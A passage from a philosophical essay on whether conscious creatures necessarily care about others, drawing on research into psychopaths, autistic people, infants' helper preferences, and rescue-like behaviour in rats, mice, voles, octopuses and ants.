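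Both arguments also depend on a picture of autism that many researchers and autistic people reject. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people goes both ways. Non-autistic people are often bad at reading autistic people, but this isn't considered a disorder of empathy. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues have found that weaker brain responses to another person's pain are associated with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, rather than with autism itself. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, but many autistic people don't have it. A general claim about what autistic people can feel or imagine is therefore likely to be false of many of them.

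In 1996, Blair gave Turiel's task to autistic children, who distinguished moral from conventional wrongs as other children do. This finding is less open to the doubts above than either theory is. Sackris's criticisms of the task also apply here, but the result is evidence against the idea that difficulty in reading other minds makes a person unable to recognize harm.

### Not understanding, not caring, or caring less

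In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy volunteers did. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. The small correlations in the meta-analysis fit this conclusion, as does the gap between what Tassy's students approved of and what they said they would do. But the tests show less about understanding, since a man can learn the usual answer about the footbridge from what other people say. Moral understanding in Hills's sense also includes explaining why an act is wrong and applying the explanation to a new case, and hardly any of these tests measure those abilities.

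Sinnott-Armstrong now argues that psychopaths don't fully understand morality, because they can state moral rules but don't appreciate them. His evidence is a task in which a word such as "murder" appears briefly before the participant judges something else. In most people the word automatically prompts a negative response. He and his collaborators found this response much reduced or absent in prisoners high in psychopathy, although words for other unpleasant things prompted the usual response. The response takes less than a second, so it is hard to fake. This is a change of emphasis for Sinnott-Armstrong, who helped to write the 2012 study that found too little evidence of a deficit. His account of the new work gives no numbers.

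His own comparison suggests a different conclusion. He took the method from research on implicit bias, where people who sincerely believe in racial equality have automatic responses that favour one race. We usually say that these people's reflexes don't match their beliefs, not that they fail to understand equality. If a person can believe in equality without the matching reflex, a psychopath could believe that murder is wrong without an automatic reaction against the word. The missing response looks more like a lack of concern than a lack of understanding.

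Some psychopaths may still not understand how bad terror feels to most people. In a prison interview, a psychopathic sex offender agreed that his victims were frightened but said he didn't really understand it, because he had been frightened himself and "it wasn't unpleasant". If he was telling the truth, he had never felt terror as most people do. This is the sort of gap Atiq and Marshall have in mind when they call indifference a kind of ignorance, except that the offender's ignorance began with his own feelings. But he could have learned from other people that terror is dreadful, just as Semler's robot could learn about pain. He also knew that his victims wanted him to stop, which was reason enough to do so.

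Victor Kumar proposes a compromise in which psychopaths partly grasp moral concepts and make "proto" moral judgements. This fits the evidence that they differ from other people only in degree. Psychopathy is a matter of degree on the checklist too, and most of the measured differences are small. But the evidence suggests that psychopaths lack concern more than understanding. In the fruit bush example, most psychopaths would have a low b, the weight they give to another's welfare, but a fairly accurate idea of how hungry their neighbour is.

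We couldn't tell from changes in behaviour whether b had risen. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* reports that long and intensive treatment can reduce psychopathic behaviour and reoffending. That is valuable whatever the cause, but a man may commit fewer crimes because he has begun to care about people or because he has learned that crime works against his own interests.

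Nobody has shown that any psychopath completely lacks concern for others, so the threshold reading could still be true if the threshold guarantees only a trace of concern. But people who say that a clear enough mind will be a good one usually hope for much more than a trace. And an offender who can discuss moral dilemmas as well as his guards evidently doesn't lack the reflective part of consciousness.

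The defender could say instead that psychopaths fall below the threshold because their emotions are shallow. This isn't circular as long as the emotions are ones like fear, which a person can feel on his own behalf. If this is right, psychopaths who feel more for themselves should be closer to normal in how they treat others. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared psychopathic prisoners with high and low anxiety, and the anxious ones gave more ordinary answers to dilemmas that involved hurting someone directly. But the study included only 48 men, and the dilemmas were hypothetical. The anxious prisoners had also scored high enough on Hare's checklist to count as psychopaths, so their anxiety hadn't given them much of a conscience, even if it affected their answers.

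## What infants and other animals show

Psychopaths seem to be as self-aware as other adults but care less about people. Babies and rats reflect far less, if at all. If they still care about others, then at least the beginnings of ethics don't depend on reflection. If some sentient creatures don't care about others at all, then the universal reading, that every conscious being has some ethical orientation, is false.

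### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known evidence that babies evaluate others comes from a puppet show, which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom described in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). A wooden shape with large eyes repeatedly tried and failed to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape, the helper, pushed it up, and sometimes a third, the hinderer, pushed it back down. When an experimenter offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. In further tests, infants preferred the helper to a neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer. The three psychologists suggested that the ability to evaluate others "may serve as the foundation for moral thought and action".

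Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and infants may just like whatever they have seen alongside bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this by varying whether the climber bounced and whether it looked towards the top of the hill. She concluded that where the climber looked mattered, because it showed the infants what the climber was trying to do.

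Other laboratories then had trouble replicating the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 reached for the helper. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment together, carried out a much larger test. Its report, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, covers 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, from 37 laboratories. Of the 302 who saw the climber, 149 (49.34 per cent) chose the helper. The others saw characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

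With 302 infants, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way. So the replication is compatible with a slight preference for helpers, perhaps 55 per cent, but not with anything like the 26 out of 28 that Hamlin and her colleagues found. The infants in both studies were about the same age, so a preference that develops later can't explain the difference unless the original result was a fluke.

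The replication tested only the hill scene, and infants may do better with other stories. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed 24 infants a bear that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit rolled the ball back and another ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for an average of 10 seconds compared with 6.6 for the other. Woo and colleagues also cite meta-analyses that find an overall preference for helpers even with the failed replications included.

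The infants' judgement seems to be fragile, though. In a second experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. Infants spent 54 per cent of their looking time on the more helpful of the two rabbits, which was not reliably more than half. They didn't look longer when the rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may not have noticed. When the inconsistent act came first, Woo and colleagues found no sign of a preference.

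Babies may still evaluate others in their first year, but the experiment that made the idea famous no longer supports it. Even a firm preference for helpers would fall far short of moral concern. According to the 2007 paper, all social animals benefit from knowing who may help or harm them. A creature that gave no weight to others' welfare (b = 0) would benefit just as much, so a baby who reaches for the helper may be choosing a useful companion.

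Slightly older children provide better evidence of concern. Robert Hepach and colleagues reported in 2012 that two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, stayed wide when they saw an adult who needed help and didn't get it. Their pupils narrowed when they helped the adult, and just as much when somebody else did. The children apparently wanted the adult to get help, whether or not it came from them. But many two-year-olds can recognise themselves in a mirror, so the experiment doesn't show whether a creature with no self-awareness could have the same concern.

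### Rats that open doors

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason housed rats in pairs for two weeks, then trapped one of each pair in a plastic tube with a door that only the free rat could open. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open the door without being taught. In comparison conditions, such as when the tube was empty or contained a toy, 5 of 40 rats did so. When a second tube held five chocolate chips, the free rats opened both tubes about equally fast and, on average, left one or two chips for their companion.

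The experimenters thought empathy explained this. Others suspected the rats just wanted company. In one version, the trapped rat was released into a separate compartment, where the free rat couldn't join it, and the free rats still opened the door. But these rats had already learned to open the door when doing so brought them company. Alan Silberberg and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats didn't learn to release a companion if, from the start, they couldn't join it.

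Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, trained rats to open the tube before putting a companion in it. The rats opened it more often and more quickly for a companion than when it was empty, but less so than for food. This result is as consistent with a wish for company as with concern for the companion. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint* (2019) attributes door-opening in mice to curiosity about the tube and a tendency to follow other mice.

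A rat might also free its companion to relieve its own distress. In 2016 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. The rats stopped freeing their companions but still opened tubes containing chocolate. So distress seems to be part of what motivates rats to free their companions. We would expect this whether a rat cares about its companion or merely finds the situation unpleasant.

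We can tell these two rats apart the same way as the creatures at the fruit bush, by giving them somewhere to go where they won't see the suffering. Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues did almost this in 2019 by adding a dark compartment where the free rat could retreat. Nearly all the rats still learned to open the door, but they took longer than rats that had no retreat. A wish for relief might explain the delay, but a rat that wanted only relief could have stayed in the dark. The experiment didn't rule out that the rats came out for company.

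*Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020) defines empathy as sharing another's emotional state, assessing the reasons for it and adopting the other's perspective. The drug experiment is some evidence that rats do the first, but none of these experiments shows that they do the other two.

### Mice and their unconscious companions

In early 2025, several teams reported that mice respond to an unconscious companion in a way that looks like first aid. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, describe mice that repeatedly pulled an anaesthetised cagemate's tongue with their teeth. Anaesthetised mice woke sooner when a companion was there to do this. The researchers also pinched the tongues, paws and backs of anaesthetised mice, and only the tongue pinches woke them sooner. Sun, Wu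 and Hong, in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, found that mice groomed the face and mouth of an unresponsive mouse and that this sped up its recovery.

A third team, Sun, Zhang and colleagues, described similar behaviour in *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (2025). Li Zhang, one of the researchers, thought it almost looked as if the mouse was trying to revive its partner (OPB, *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates*, 2025).

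Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse’s intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, doubts that the mice Zhang's team studied intended to rescue other mice. The unconscious and dead mice lay on their backs, which mice rarely do, while the "sleeping" mice in the comparison group lay on their bellies. A gaping mouth in an unusual position may be enough to trigger grooming, and a mouse that grooms an open mouth may end up pulling the tongue. Arakawa adds that mice also eat each other under some conditions, so if tongue-pulling shows a wish to rescue, cannibalism would have to show a wish to murder.

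Arakawa's explanation is harder to accept because the teams disagree about dead mice. Zhang's team found that mice treated dead companions much like unconscious ones, but Cao and colleagues found that mice pulled the tongues only of living companions. If Cao's team is right, the mice respond to some sign of life as well as to an open mouth. They could still do so without any idea of what would help.

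Whether a helper intends to help is a separate question from whether it feels concern. A toddler who pats a crying adult may have no idea how patting helps. According to *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice* (2025), mice became distressed when they encountered an anaesthetised companion, and helping it also reduced their own stress. This again fits both concern and a wish for relief. In *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) mention another possibility, that the helper is preparing for a potential threat. A motionless companion might mean that a predator is near.

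### Rowlands on moral subjects

Suppose that some animals do help because another's suffering upsets them. Rowlands thinks they would then be acting morally, although nobody could hold them responsible. In Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, one of his examples is an elephant called Grace. She tried to lift Eleanor, a dying matriarch from another family, back onto her feet, and stayed beside her as night fell. If Grace were human, he says, we wouldn't hesitate to say what moved her. His argument runs roughly as follows:

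1. Some emotions make sense only if a moral claim is true. Indignation at someone, for example, is misplaced unless he has done something wrong.
2. Sympathy for a suffering companion is like this, because it makes sense only if her suffering is bad.
3. A creature can have such an emotion without being able to think about the moral claim, just as it can fear a snake without having the concept of danger.
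4. If sympathy moves it to help, a moral consideration has moved it.
5. So this creature is a moral subject.

The argument is meant to show only that nothing in the idea of morality excludes animals. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Can Animals Be Moral?* explains that for Rowlands the remaining question is how to interpret the evidence we already have, not how to collect more. That seems too optimistic, because adding the dark compartment gave us a new reason to prefer one interpretation of the rats' behaviour to another.

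Korsgaard would object to the fourth step because Grace can't step back from her sympathy, so it would push her towards Eleanor much as thirst pushes her towards water. Rowlands replies that stepping back doesn't give us the control that Kantians want. When I ask whether to act on a desire, my answer depends on other thoughts and attitudes, which I may control no better than the desire. If I need to step back from those too, I will never finish. So reflection can't be what turns a mere push into a moral motive.

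This is a good reply to the claim about control, but a Kantian can still say that reflection lets us notice when sympathy is leading us astray, as it might lead Barbara Herman's helpful man to assist an art thief. Rowlands can accept this and say that Grace is less reliable than we are but still a moral being.

Rowlands does think responsibility requires more understanding than Grace has. In IAI's *Animal Morality*, he recalls that medieval courts tried and executed animals, and calls this silly. It is harder to say whether we should praise animals. Arpaly praises Huck Finn for responding to Jim's humanity. If good will is enough to deserve praise, Grace seems to deserve some too, which would make her partly responsible for what she does.

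### Whether sympathy is a moral reason

In the IAI debate *Sorell vs Rowlands*, the philosopher Tom Sorell objects that an act can prevent harm without being done for that reason. He argues that morality requires "the right results for the right reasons", and that whether a reason is the right kind often depends on how much weight the agent gives to its own interests.

In reply, Rowlands describes in the IAI debate a rhesus monkey that could get food only by giving another monkey an electric shock. In his telling, the monkey refused to eat for twelve days and nearly starved. This looks impressive by Sorell's own standard, since the monkey gave up a great deal. But we don't know what it was trying to avoid. It may have found watching the other monkey's reaction to the shocks more unpleasant than hunger, in which case it was protecting itself.

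Rowlands accuses Sorell of "moral intellectualism", the view that nobody acts morally without being able to think about the act in moral terms. We don't usually require this of people. A man who pulls a child out of a pond may think only about the child, and we would think less of him if he had first checked that rescuing her was his duty. Unlike Grace, though, he could say afterwards why it mattered. Sorell can therefore insist that the reason is the man's own partly because he is able to give it, even when he doesn't.

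Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, makes a similar objection with the opposite aim. She argues that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral reasons but don't act for them, because acting for a reason requires being able to keep track of it. But she thinks some animals can keep track of reasons and are responsible for what they do. In her view, Rowlands denies this only because he demands a kind of autonomy that is an ideal even for human beings.

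Véliz made much the same distinction about moral zombies. Rowlands has a better answer than the defenders of moral zombies, because Grace can feel distress. But distress alone doesn't show that she is tracking Eleanor's suffering. We would need to see her behaviour change with Eleanor's needs, for instance by trying something else when lifting failed and stopping once Eleanor was comfortable. This seems a fair test of whether a creature acts for a reason, and a creature could pass it without being able to state the reason.

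### Monsó's behaviour readers

An animal that helps may not know that others have minds. Psychologists use "mindreading" to mean attributing thoughts and feelings to others, and it is uncertain which animals can do it. A creature without it would be a behaviour reader, which notices squeals and trembling but never thinks of them as signs of pain. According to Monsó's earlier paper *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers*, philosophers have thought that such a creature couldn't be moral because it couldn't reflect on its own motives and couldn't understand that others have a welfare.

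Rowlands's reply to Korsgaard, if it succeeds, deals with the first reason. Monsó, in *Morality without mindreading*, answers the second by describing a very simple form of empathy. A dog that hears a child sobbing might become distressed about the sobbing, not just fall into a bad mood because of it, and lick the child's face. If the dog reliably reacts this way, its distress presents the sobbing as bad, although the dog has no idea that the child is sad. Monsó concludes that the dog's emotion has moral content and that at least one kind of moral motivation doesn't need mindreading. She allows that moral judgements may in practice involve it.

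Her argument challenges the claim that ethical orientation requires some representation of others' welfare. In the formula for the creatures at the fruit bush, the dog would give weight to sobbing, whereas a person would give weight to sadness. Since sobbing and sadness usually go together, the dog would usually do what a kind person would.

The difficulty arises when the sobbing stops but the child is still suffering. A dog that wants the sobbing to stop would be equally satisfied if someone put a pillow over the child's face. Monsó could answer that the dog's distress moves it to comfort the child, not simply to end the noise, and that a dog licking a child's face isn't trying to silence the child. But this only describes what the dog does. If the dog doesn't represent anything beyond the noise, it is hard to see what makes its distress concern for the child, except that it leads to behaviour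 that children find comforting. Such a dog would also do nothing for a child who suffered quietly.

Monsó's dog still has something valuable, and a newborn or a psychopath may have less of it. In terms of the four elements of ethical orientation, the dog notices signs of suffering, acts on them, and may care in a rudimentary way, but it has no moral understanding. Monsó and Rowlands have shown that a creature could be moved by another's distress without much reflection. But their arguments start with a creature that already has such emotions, so they don't establish which sentient creatures have them.

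### Animals that live alone

Rats, mice, monkeys and elephants are all social mammals. If they care about one another, the reason might be that they are conscious or that they live together, and we can't learn which by studying more social mammals. We also need to study animals that feel but live mostly alone.

Prairie voles and meadow voles allow an unusually close comparison because they are closely related, but prairie voles form lasting pairs and meadow voles are much less social. James Burkett and colleagues reported in 2016 that prairie voles groomed a familiar partner much more if it had just been through something stressful, even though they hadn't seen what happened. Meadow voles showed no such increase. Nothing suggests that meadow voles have a less vivid or simpler consciousness than prairie voles. But they may have failed to notice the stress, noticed it and not cared, or cared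 and not groomed. They also aren't strictly solitary, since they tolerate company better in winter, when they share nests.

Octopuses are more distantly related to us. In 2021 Robyn Crook found that octopuses avoided a chamber where they had been after an injection of acid, and preferred one where they had received a local anaesthetic for it. This is good evidence that they feel pain. They can also solve problems and remember the solutions, but most species live alone, and some eat their own kind. I know of no experiment that offers an octopus the chance to free another. An octopus mother guards her eggs without eating until she dies, so she may care about them, but she may also be following an instinct that involves no idea of how they are faring.

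Helping also varies within a species, depending on social experience. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, found that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of another, unless they had lived with a rat of that strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own. So b seems to depend partly on whom a rat has known, as Hume thought it did in humans.

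Lee, Lu and Zuo (2026), in *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, instead studied the effects of isolating mice. Mice that had always lived in groups groomed a stressed mouse more than a calm one, whether or not the mouse was familiar. Mice that had lived alone since weaning didn't, and they couldn't tell stressed mice from calm ones. Two weeks alone just after weaning were enough to cause both deficits, and two months of company afterwards didn't reverse them. Adult mice that spent two weeks alone also no longer groomed the stressed mouse, but they could still tell which one it was.

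The adult mice show, on a small scale, the gap between noticing and acting. McDowell thought people acquire moral sensitivity through upbringing, and mice seem to need some upbringing even for this much simpler response. The isolated mice were presumably as conscious as the others, but they may have been more fearful. Only isolated mice froze in front of the cups that held the other animals, and fear alone might stop a mouse from helping.

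Social life can also lead animals whose consciousness is much more doubtful to rescue each other. After a fight, Matabele ants carry injured nestmates home, where they can recover. According to DocCheck, two chemical compounds trigger the rescue, and mathematical models suggest that rescuing makes colonies nearly a third larger. An ant could do this without feeling anything about its nestmate, so rescue behaviour alone is poor evidence of concern. To infer concern, we also need some sign that the helper's response depends on how the other animal is faring.

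So far, the pattern follows social life more closely than degree of consciousness. This fits Darwin's view that social instincts come first, and those instincts may have begun with parental care. UCLA Health describes a 2026 study in which the brain circuits that mice use to care for their young also drove them to comfort distressed adults. But researchers have varied social life much more carefully than consciousness, so we can't conclude that consciousness makes no difference. A more reflective animal might extend its concern to more individuals or work out better ways to help them.

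To separate the two influences, we would need to vary one while holding the other fixed. The comparison between the two vole species comes close to varying only social life. A better version would give both species the rats' test, with a dark place to retreat to and no chance of joining the freed companion, so that neither relief nor company could explain the result.

Comparing orangutans with rhesus monkeys would help separate the effects of reflection from those of social life. Orangutans can recognise themselves in mirrors but live largely alone, whereas rhesus monkeys live in troops and usually fail the mirror test without training. If orangutans did more for a distressed stranger than the monkeys, that would be some evidence that self-awareness adds to concern. It wouldn't be conclusive, because orangutan mothers look after each of their young for years, and the species descends from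 more sociable apes. A reflective animal with no history of parental care or group life would be a much better test, but nobody has found one.
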